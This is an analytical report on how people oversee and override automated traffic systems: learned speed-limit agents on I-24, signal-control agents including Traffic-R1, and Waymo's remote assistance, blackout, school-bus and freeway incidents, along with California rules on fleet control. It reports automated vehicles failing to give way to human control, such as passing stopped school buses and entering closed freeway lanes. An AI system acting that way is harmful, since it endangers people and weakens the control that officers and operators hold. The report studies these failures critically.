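Results from the control room suggest that staff have used only a little of the nine-minute head start. In Castro and Barbour's report, detection time fell by only 7% after the new system arrived. The two studies may define detection differently, and most staff may still wait for a report as they did before. The technicians told the project's evaluators that the system detected incidents sooner and made their work more efficient.

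The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), a summary of the same project, adds that the average time to clear an incident fell from 333 to 267 minutes. Averages this long presumably include much more than ordinary collisions. A speed-limit agent doesn't clear incidents itself, so it could shorten clearance times only through earlier detection or fewer follow-on crashes. New cameras, lane signs and emergency pull-offs on the corridor are at least as likely to have helped.

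### How good the warnings were

A low limit on I-24 is mainly a warning about slow traffic ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested the warnings with data from 276 cameras that track individual vehicles along four miles of the road. They counted a warning as a success if the sign showed 30 mph and the vehicle passing it then dropped below 30 before the next gantry. A warning was false if the sign showed 30 but the vehicle never went slower than 40. The test covered seven westbound signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024.

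The learned policy gave a successful warning in 88.6% of the situations that needed one, compared with 74.4% for the earlier rules. False warnings were rare with both, at 1.6% and 1.7%. This comparison is the best evidence that learning itself improved something on a real road, because both programs received the same radar data on the same mornings. However, only the learned policy controlled the signs, while the old rules ran in the background and could not influence the traffic. A full test would have let each program control the signs on alternate days.

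Better sensors would have closed about half of the remaining gap. The same policy's success rate rose to 94.0% when its input was speed data from the cameras instead of the radar. The radar speeds are averaged over 90 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels a mile and a half, so the agents always work from slightly old and less detailed data.

The cameras also showed that a system's own data can be a misleading test of its performance. When the researchers scored the warnings with the radar that feeds the agents, the success rate was 98.0%, nearly ten points too high. If the radar misses a brief slowdown, the agent doesn't respond to it and the test doesn't count it. An operator who checks an agent's work on a screen fed by the agent's sensors has the same problem, so she needs a second source, such as a camera, to oversee it properly.

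### What happened to crashes

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that the system cut the crash rate by 26%, but the body doesn't derive that number. The paper compares the year before the variable speed limits started, on 20 June 2023, with the year after. It separates crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning it showed a speed limit below its maximum. The totals in the table are sums of the two rows above them.

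| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The reasoning is presumably that crashes would have risen anyway, as they did when the signs were inactive, so the system both cancelled that rise and produced a fall. Calculated correctly, with ratios, the reduction is about 24%. A bigger problem is the assumption that free-flowing traffic shows what would have happened in congested traffic. Different kinds of crashes happen in the two conditions, and a factor that increases crashes in free-flowing traffic may not increase them in congestion.

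Total crashes hardly changed between the two years. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%, far less than 26%.

The split between active and inactive periods also calls for caution. No signs existed in the earlier year, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to estimate when a sign would have been active. The table counts crashes per month without adjusting for how many hours the signs were active. If the signs smoothed traffic enough to be active less often, some crashes would move from the active row to the inactive row without having been prevented.

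The main problem for the argument about learned agents is that they controlled the signs for only about three and a half months of the twelve-month "after" period. They went live in March 2024 and the period ended that June, so the signs followed the older rules for most of it. Even if the whole fall in crashes was real, variable speed limits in general deserve most of the credit. U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22% fall in fatal and injury crash rates in Virginia with an algorithm that it calls "proactive", so a fall of this size does not show that learning made the difference.

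The halving of secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier one, is more persuasive because the change is large and the signs are meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue. However, this result comes from the same mixed year.

Later results cover more of the time the agents were in operation and show smaller effects. Castro and Barbour report the 14% and 12% figures separately and omit the 26% figure. They also compare the two and a half years before the signs launched with the year and a half after, through the end of 2024. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of that comparison, primary crashes fell from 1,811 to 1,679 a year (7%), rear-end collisions from 770 to 697, and fatal collisions from nine to eight, while traffic grew by 8%. The learned policy ran for a little over half of the later period.

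Other measures introduced on the corridor between 2018 and 2025 included upgraded signals, longer ramps, emergency pull-offs, new message signs and lane signs (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026, entry on a further evaluation). Stantec, which led the project's evaluation, had also managed the project. The better warnings give some reason to think that the agents prevented a few crashes, but the crash counts can't separate the agents' effect from that of the old rules or the changes to the road.

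### Why signals are harder

After a crash, setting speed limits is easier for an agent than timing signals. The I-24 policy was trained on queues behind a merging ramp. A queue behind a crash has similar speeds and occupancy, and the right response is the same, a series of falling limits on the approach. When a junction's exit is blocked, however, a signal agent may need to give the green light to different traffic even though its readings look ordinary. The agents' quick reactions on I-24 are therefore little reason to trust a signal agent after a crash.

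Mistakes are also less harmful on the motorway than at traffic signals, because drivers who can see a clear road can ignore a needlessly low limit of 30 but can't safely ignore a red light. The researchers expected low compliance, so they trained the policy on the assumption that only 5% of drivers would obey the limit.

Learned control is still rare at real junctions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* names some obstacles, including training that takes too long and studies that simplify the structure of signal timings. In *A Fusion Approach of Reinforcement Learning and Traffic Engineering in Multiple Traffic Signal Control* (2026), Yamamoto and Izawa, of the Japanese company Omron, argue that field engineers would find advanced multi-agent methods too troublesome to understand and operate, and that these methods would offer little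 explanation when something went wrong. Engineers who can't tell why an agent chose a green light have a poor basis for overriding it.

In simulation, a simple independent agent controlled each of three signals, within a minimum and a maximum time for every phase. These limits resemble the I-24 guards. At the central junction, the main road's green lasts at least 19 seconds, even if the agent tries to end it sooner, and the lights change at 69 seconds regardless of what the agent chooses.

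Without these limits, the agents often ended a main-road green after about 3 seconds, and vehicles lost an average of 129 seconds each. With the limits, the average loss fell to 95 seconds, compared with 116 seconds under fixed timings.

Another rule, by contrast, raised the average loss to 323 seconds when used alone. Yamamoto and Izawa wanted neighbouring signals to turn green together, as traffic engineers often arrange, so they made the outer junctions hold or change their lights to match the central one. As a result, lights stayed green for empty roads until the central junction changed, or ended a side street's green after 3 seconds to match it. Although the rule came from sound engineering practice, it would have caused severe delays on real roads, so fixed rules that take priority over an agent need as much testing as the agent.

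### Traffic-R1 and the people who check its plans

A large Chinese city has deployed a different kind of learned controller, built from a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, trained the model by reinforcement learning in two stages. It first practised on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts either chose the right signal phase themselves or checked a larger model's suggestion, which was also tested in a simulator. It then practised on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. Each junction has its own copy of the model, and neighbouring copies can exchange messages. The system resembles MARL, though its agents reason in words and share a far more general starting point.

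Traffic-R1 works at ten junctions in an unnamed commercial district and serves about 55,000 drivers a day. Because the government requires oversight, it cannot control the lights directly, as it does in simulation. Instead, another program uses the past 30 days of traffic to forecast the next day, and Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan from the forecast. The authorities then evaluate and revise the plan before it takes effect, which is workable for one plan a day.

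Traffic-R1 responds to incidents in real time, and the paper mentions human review only for the daily plans. If that is the whole arrangement, people have the final word on routine traffic and the software acts alone when there is a crash, which reverses the usual argument that people should take over in emergencies. This can be defended because there is more time to review a plan the day before than during an emergency, although a crash is also when the agent is most likely to be wrong.

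In one test relevant to that risk, the researchers collected 200 descriptions of real incidents, along with traffic managers' responses, and asked the model to choose a signal phase for each. It agreed with the managers in 85% of cases and differed in the other 30. The managers' responses do not always suit similar incidents. In one case, an accident in the eastbound lane has caused congestion, and the recorded response is to give east-west traffic a green light. That clears the queue if cars can get past the wreck, but makes the congestion worse if they can't.

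To measure the effect on the street, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and its previous method for six weeks. Under the previous method, staff designed the plans and dealt with incidents. The figures, except those for working hours, cover weekdays from 4 to 7.30 pm.

| Measure | Previous method | With Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
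| Staff working hours | more than 2 | more than 0.5 | about −75% |

The abstract describes the same trial more cautiously, with queues more than 5% shorter and half the workload. Alternating weeks is a better design than a before-and-after comparison because both methods are tested on the same road in the same season. But three weeks of each is short, and Zou and colleagues don't report how much the queues varied from day to day. One unusually busy week could explain much of a 9% difference.

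The trial also can't show how much the model and its reviewers each contributed to the shorter queues, because people corrected the model's draft plans before they were used on the street. If the reviewers changed hardly anything, the city might reasonably drop the daily check, but if they removed a dangerous plan every week, it should keep the check even if it is very burdensome. The number of revisions would show which was the case, but the results don't include it.

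The labour saving is small in absolute terms. If the hours are daily totals for the district, a drop from about 2 hours to about 0.5 frees 9 minutes per junction per day. Across a city of several thousand junctions, that would be hundreds of hours a day, which explains the interest. The saving would also remove most of the routine planning that helps staff get to know their junctions, and they would need that knowledge to spot a bad draft.

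### What cities announce

Other cities report much larger systems but give far less detail. In November 2026, Dubai's transport authority described plans to link every traffic signal in the emirate to one control centre by early 2027 and have AI adjust the timings. It expects at least 10% less congestion at signals, according to Gulf News' *All traffic signals to be linked to Al Barsha control centre*. The announcement doesn't identify the method as MARL or any other form of learning, or specify what an operator at the centre could override.

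Shanghai uses AI to ease congestion at more than 1,200 junctions. People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026), a report in Japanese, gives an average rise in speed of 4.1% at those junctions and 14.3% on 15 major road sections, but it doesn't name the method or describe the operators' powers. Its one worked example has a clear division of labour between the AI and the traffic authorities. AI analysis traced constant jams outside a hospital to a cause unrelated to the signals, cars queueing on the road for a full car park. The authorities then coordinated 20 junctions in the area, and average speed rose by 13.2% even though traffic had grown.

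The label "smart" is a poor guide to how a traffic signal works. In January 2026, Nashville announced "smart signals" at 36 junctions near the agents on I-24. The Tennessee Tribune's *Metro Nashville unveils new smart signals operating on Lebanon Pike* (2026) explains that these signals select from a menu of timings according to traffic conditions. An operator can know every plan on a fixed menu in advance, but when a policy picks each phase afresh, she has to judge its choices as they come.

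### Staffing the override

American road agencies have recently moved from discussing whether to use AI to working out how to run it. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025) records a June 2025 online meeting at which 43 practitioners from 28 agencies discussed current uses and opportunities. (TSMO stands for transportation systems management and operations, the trade's term for running roads rather than building them.) Eleven months later, 20 agencies and national partner organisations met in Sacramento for two days on the same subject. By then, according to the center's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report*, they were discussing how agencies set AI up, pay for it, contract for it, govern it and staff it.

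Caltrans, which hosted the meeting, describes two generative AI platforms outside signal control that help staff analyse scattered data (Caltrans, 2026). The department defined success criteria and risk reviews before either platform went into production, and one took 18 months to move from proof of concept to production. It also set up a subcommittee on generative AI in 2025. These tools advise professionals who have time to check their output. An agent that changes a sign every 30 seconds needs the same preparation, plus someone on shift who can act when it goes wrong.

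Whether an operator can step in depends on staffing and contracts. On I-24, the state transport department runs the corridor, Vanderbilt University led the development of the AI, the Southwest Research Institute worked with Vanderbilt on the software, and the engineering firm Arcadis managed control room operations. An operator who wants to cap the posted speeds on an icy night needs to know that she may do so without first contacting the other organizations. She also needs someone to call who understands the policy if the agents behave strangely around her cap.

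## Incident records from robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi incidents are evidence about how a small staff shares control with thousands of automated vehicles. They are not evidence about how MARL agents behave, because robotaxi companies have not documented their fleets as MARL systems. Most of the detailed records concern Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's fleet had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and its recalls that November covered 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

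### Seventy people for three thousand vehicles

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote staff help their vehicles. Most said that their staff advise the vehicles rather than drive them, and that the software can reject the advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora driverless truck should still do something safe, such as pull off the freeway, if nobody answers it. Tesla also lets remote staff drive, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though nobody had used it outside training.

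Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty, split about equally between the United States and the Philippines, according to its letter to Markey. There is one agent for every 43 vehicles, and each agent takes the next request from a common pool.

A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a remote assistance centre in the US, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. At 25 mph, a car moves 1.7 m in the shorter time and 2.8 m in the longer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), treats such delays as a serious risk, although it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Because the remote agents don't steer, the wait for a free agent matters much more. Waymo says requests are answered within seconds on average, but an average over ordinary days doesn't show how long the wait would be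 during a surge in requests.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a count of requests would mislead, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, which Markey had asked for as well.

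The number of staff is a poor substitute for the missing figure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. Assuming an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents who never paused could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for about every 3 miles of driving. What Waymo has published is also consistent with the agents being idle nearly all the time and answering once every 300 miles.

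### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote human agent to confirm that it may go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout. This time, requests came in faster than the agents could answer them, and cars waited at junctions.

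In January, Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's dispatchers and firefighters. The table combines both sources.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2.20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
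| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to bring cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5.28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5.43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo that is blocking a fire engine's route |
| 5.53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the fire |
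| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |

Waymo's fleet coped for about five hours after the power cut, whereas most of the fleet in the earlier queueing example stopped within minutes. Waymo doesn't explain why the trouble started when it did. The sun set just before 5 pm, which may have made dark junctions harder for the cars to interpret, or the outage may have reached busier streets by then.

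Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused to disclose how many cars had stalled. Waymo released figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. People had to retrieve it after the rest, which numbered at most 64.

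Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates how many cars were stuck at dark signals. A car that blocked a lane for half an hour and then drove away still counts among the 96%. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it doesn't separate the crossings that a human agent confirmed from those the cars made alone. Neither total shows how often the cars needed help or how long they waited for it.

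The city identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many more because its staff were busy with the emergency, and it cautions that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but a car already waiting at a junction still needs a response to its request for help or has to be towed.

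People had trouble reaching Waymo too. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars, according to the official summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. So the surge that left the cars without advice also delayed the city's calls to get them moved.

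Mayor Daniel Lurie finally phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road. Waymo complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). SFMTA says an earlier emergency, in June 2025, had also required a text from the mayor. A phone call between two executives can work as an override for a whole fleet, but a city can't rely on it because either person might be unreachable.

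Fortune (2025) reports that safety researcher Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is mostly right, because the cars did what their designers had intended. But the designers had also decided that a car should stay where it was, even at a junction, if nobody answered its request. In effect, the cars treated no answer as a refusal, so the human agents controlled whether a car could cross even when none of them was looking at the junction.

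### More decisive cars, more staff, or one decision for the whole jam

Waymo's main remedy is to let the cars make more decisions themselves. Updates give them information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also added an alert that goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told reporters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure backup staff are available in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail. In her view, the point of remote staff is to be there when the automated system doesn't respond as it should.

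For dark traffic signals alone, Waymo's remedy of marking a region looks better than using backup staff, who would have had to start within minutes, as in the queueing example. Marking a region lets a person settle hundreds of crossings with a single decision, so people still control the rule but no longer control each crossing.

But the remedy addresses a past emergency. On 4 July 2026, several Waymos got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco until their batteries died, and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Better handling of dark signals wouldn't help a car with a dead battery. More remote staff might have rerouted some cars earlier, but couldn't have recharged them.

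More decisive cars also carry a risk. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. There, a car that expected a four-way stop because of a regional marker might set off when its turn came, even though an officer was signalling it to wait.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require staff to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Suppose three cars wait in line at a dark junction and each has sent a question. Nothing moves if staff answer the last car and then the middle one, but answering the front car frees the lane so the other two can move up. Staff should therefore rank requests by how many vehicles each answer would release, which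 depends on where all the cars are.

Soon after the event, Smith also guessed at its cause. Mobile networks might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo has confirmed a backlog, but not whether poor ranking of requests made it worse.

Smith also argues that the "minimal risk condition", the safe state a driverless car should reach without help, needs a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the category of cars that still depend on a human driver. Under a stricter definition, Waymo could keep its confirmation checks, but a car that had no answer would have to clear the lane before waiting.

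The blackout doesn't show how much each remedy would have helped, because Waymo hasn't published how long its cars waited or how many agents were working that evening. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written with Smith on emergency planning, wants regulators to make companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. A simulated blackout could show how much each remedy helps by testing the new software with the usual staff, then the old software with extra staff.

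### When firefighters have to move the car

The fire crew at the substation had to move the Waymo themselves before other units could get in. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stalled Waymos also blocked public transport in seven of the 42 reported incidents and held up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

SFMTA sets out what San Francisco's firefighters do when an automated vehicle is in their way. They first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone and speaker. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release it to the firefighters, who then drive it away.

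Under this procedure, the people who can see the fire get control last. The order makes sense on an ordinary day, when the company answers at once and a firefighter might otherwise move a car that was about to leave. In the blackout, the second step could take most of an hour. A direct release for firefighters would avoid the wait, but the company would need a way to keep thieves from using it.

Similar incidents have happened without a blackout. In August 2025, a Waymo couldn't get past slow traffic near a roadside fire on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, even with remote assistance. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Blasting News (2026), an Italian site, counts this among at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move a stuck Waymo, and reports that the company declined to give a total.

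Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout, while the city had documented at least four and suspected more. According to SFCTA, city officials and Waymo now agree that first responders have to move disabled vehicles too often. The city's supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes would be enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

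### The school bus in Austin

In the blackout, human help came too late. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, it came promptly and was wrong.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote agent a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals", and another car passed while it waited for a reply. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

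The software had correctly stopped the car, which then drove on because of the human agent's answer. Waymo's software can reject a human agent's advice, but Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on this safeguard. The safeguard probably works better for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But in this case the software had requested help with the signals, presumably because it was uncertain about them, so it had little independent basis for rejecting the answer.

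A wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left, while a wrong "No" sent it past children who were boarding. Waymo could therefore let a car wait on one agent's answer but require a second agent to agree before it passes a possible school bus. This would take more staff time, but only for this type of question.

Why the agent answered "No" is still unknown. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks like a strong explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the concern about foreign licences applies to staff in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the stop arms stayed out long enough for six vehicles to pass. (Five of those six had human drivers, who needed no remote agent to get it wrong.)

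The case is also not typical of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passings before Waymo's recall in December 2025. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its signals. Waymo had designed its software to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including buses. The company attributed the problem to software and issued an update as the remedy.

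People outside the company tried to intervene in those cases too. The school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was fixed. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it had stopped operating near schools at those times or planned to. The district had recognized the danger and proposed a simple way to avoid it, but had no power to make Waymo comply.

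The update may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus passings it was reviewing had happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Nobody outside Waymo can work out from these cases how often remote agents are wrong. The bus in the January case had cameras that film passing vehicles, and a school district was watching for violations. If an agent gives a wrong answer about a double-parked van, there may be no camera and no complaint. Correct answers leave no public record, so outsiders can't count the violations that agents prevented either.

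The number of requests is also missing. If the agents answered one every 3 miles, they would give about 1.3 million answers a week, and at one every 300 miles, about 13,000. One wrong answer a week would mean an error rate a hundred times higher in the second case. Waymo could supply both numbers, since it logs every interaction and grades its agents on correctness and handling time, but it told Markey that incident-level logs were confidential.

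### Closed lanes and police orders

A person on the road can take control by closing a lane or holding up a hand. In May 2026, a police officer directing traffic in Austin signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the traffic cleared, the Waymo drove into the junction without permission and collided with another car. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall that followed, explains that the software didn't reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. A crash report that appears to describe the same collision gives a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries (NHTSA, 2026).

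The officer's override worked and then lapsed, much as a scheduled plan change once erased a control-room operator's signal timings. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

That same day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often to protect people clearing a crash further on. Hogan found it confusing the first time but stayed behind the patrol car. The day before, three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

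Neither problem was new. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo had begun carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, paused the rides in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed them in July. A passenger in one of the May incidents saw construction signs and police lights ahead while the car sped up.

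NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing on those earlier cases, says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Remote assistance is a weak defence against both failures because, as Koopman warned, a car that fails to detect its own error never requests help. Even ten times as many remote agents would have made no difference. In the blackout, by contrast, the cars requested help too often.

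From 1 October to 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, Waymo's staff limited where the whole fleet could drive, to keep cars away from such lanes. Three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November, and Waymo tightened the limits over the next two days. This kind of restriction doesn't rely on a car detecting its own confusion, but staff must know which lanes are closed.

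California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though it continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

None of the 11 closed-lane cases caused a collision or an injury. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million miles. If that is right, replacing the software with a human driver on ordinary trips would probably lead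 to more deaths. But on nearly all of those miles, presumably nobody was trying to stop or redirect the car. A good crash record is therefore weak evidence that a car will give way when a police officer or a road crew takes control.

To return to the freeways, Waymo must show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company had applied a temporary fix to all 4,488 vehicles by 11 November but was still working on the permanent one when it announced the recall. The ban was still in force in late November, and Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reported that there was no date for driverless freeway rides to resume.

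## Laws and operating rules that assign control

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. Rules the department adopted that April let it restrict where and when a company's cars drive and how many it runs, as well as suspend its permit. Lawmakers and regulators have settled much about who may give orders to such a fleet, but less about when the software should give way without an order, and almost nothing about cases where an operator disagrees with a learned signal controller.

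| Rule | Who may command | How fast | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic law at junctions | Police and traffic officers, over any signal | At once | The driver who disobeys |
| California DMV rules, from July 2026 | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | 30 seconds to reach a person, 2 minutes to redirect the fleet | The company, through limits on its permit |
| California's SB 1246, from July 2028 | The same people, plus traffic and parking staff for some requests | Immediate dispatch of a technician | The company, up to $10,000 per vehicle |
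| Federal letter to developers, July 2026 | Nobody new | No deadline | No new penalty |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Overseers whom the road authority appoints | No deadline | The supplier or the authority |

### Police and emergency vehicles at junctions

California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) likewise ranks an authorised official's instructions above signals, signs and road markings. Both rules apply however the signal is timed, so an officer's directions would still take priority if a learned agent replaced a fixed timing plan. California's rule also covers automated cars, because a company must certify to the DMV that it has designed its software to comply with the Vehicle Code.

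But the rule governs drivers, not signal agents. While an officer directs traffic, the agent may keep changing the lights, and the rule doesn't require anyone to notify the agents at neighbouring junctions. It also gives the operator in the control room no power over the agent. Her power depends on the road authority's procedures and software, which on I-24 let her lower a speed limit but not raise one.

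Emergency vehicles can take control of traffic signals. A transmitter on a fire engine, or a message from the dispatch system, makes the signal controller leave its normal programme and give the engine a green light. The US manual on traffic control devices still doesn't allow this switch to shorten or skip a yellow light. For competing requests, the manual's 2009 edition recommends ranking vehicles by their importance and how hard they are to stop. The order is trains, boats (at lifting bridges), fire engines and ambulances, police cars, then public transport, but it doesn't settle which of two ambulances on crossing roads should go first.

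### Orders to a whole fleet

Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless cars on California's roads have had to provide a free emergency telephone line, and a two-way voice link in each car. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer calls on either within 30 seconds. The company's staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

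A dispatcher, police officer or firefighter can also clear an area by sending the company a location and a duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. In 2025, San Francisco had to rely on phone calls from the mayor to do this.

California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stronger power, under which cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. The regulation itself sets a deadline only for sending the order, not for emptying the area. A car at 25 mph covers 0.8 miles in two minutes, and a car boxed in behind a fire engine can't leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department cut its draft back to the wording of the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute.

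The power also covers only emergencies, which the rules define as sudden and unexpected. A school district that wanted robotaxis kept away at pick-up time, as Austin's did, couldn't use it, because pick-up happens on a regular schedule.

### Where assistance becomes driving

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs any part of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage, or alerts the software that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. The legal definition of the driving task excludes choosing destinations and waypoints, so someone who sets a row of waypoints around roadworks is assisting, even if the car follows nearly the same path as it would if she were steering.

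The distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants matters most for who may do the job. A remote driver needs a DMV permit and a driving licence held for at least three years, with at most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs training and a valid driving licence, but the rule doesn't specify where the licence must be issued.

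SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, widens this gap. From 1 July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Remote assistants are exempt, so Waymo could keep using assistants in the Philippines. The legislature declared in the law's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), that public safety requires even people who provide "remote input" to be in the country, but no operative section makes this a duty.

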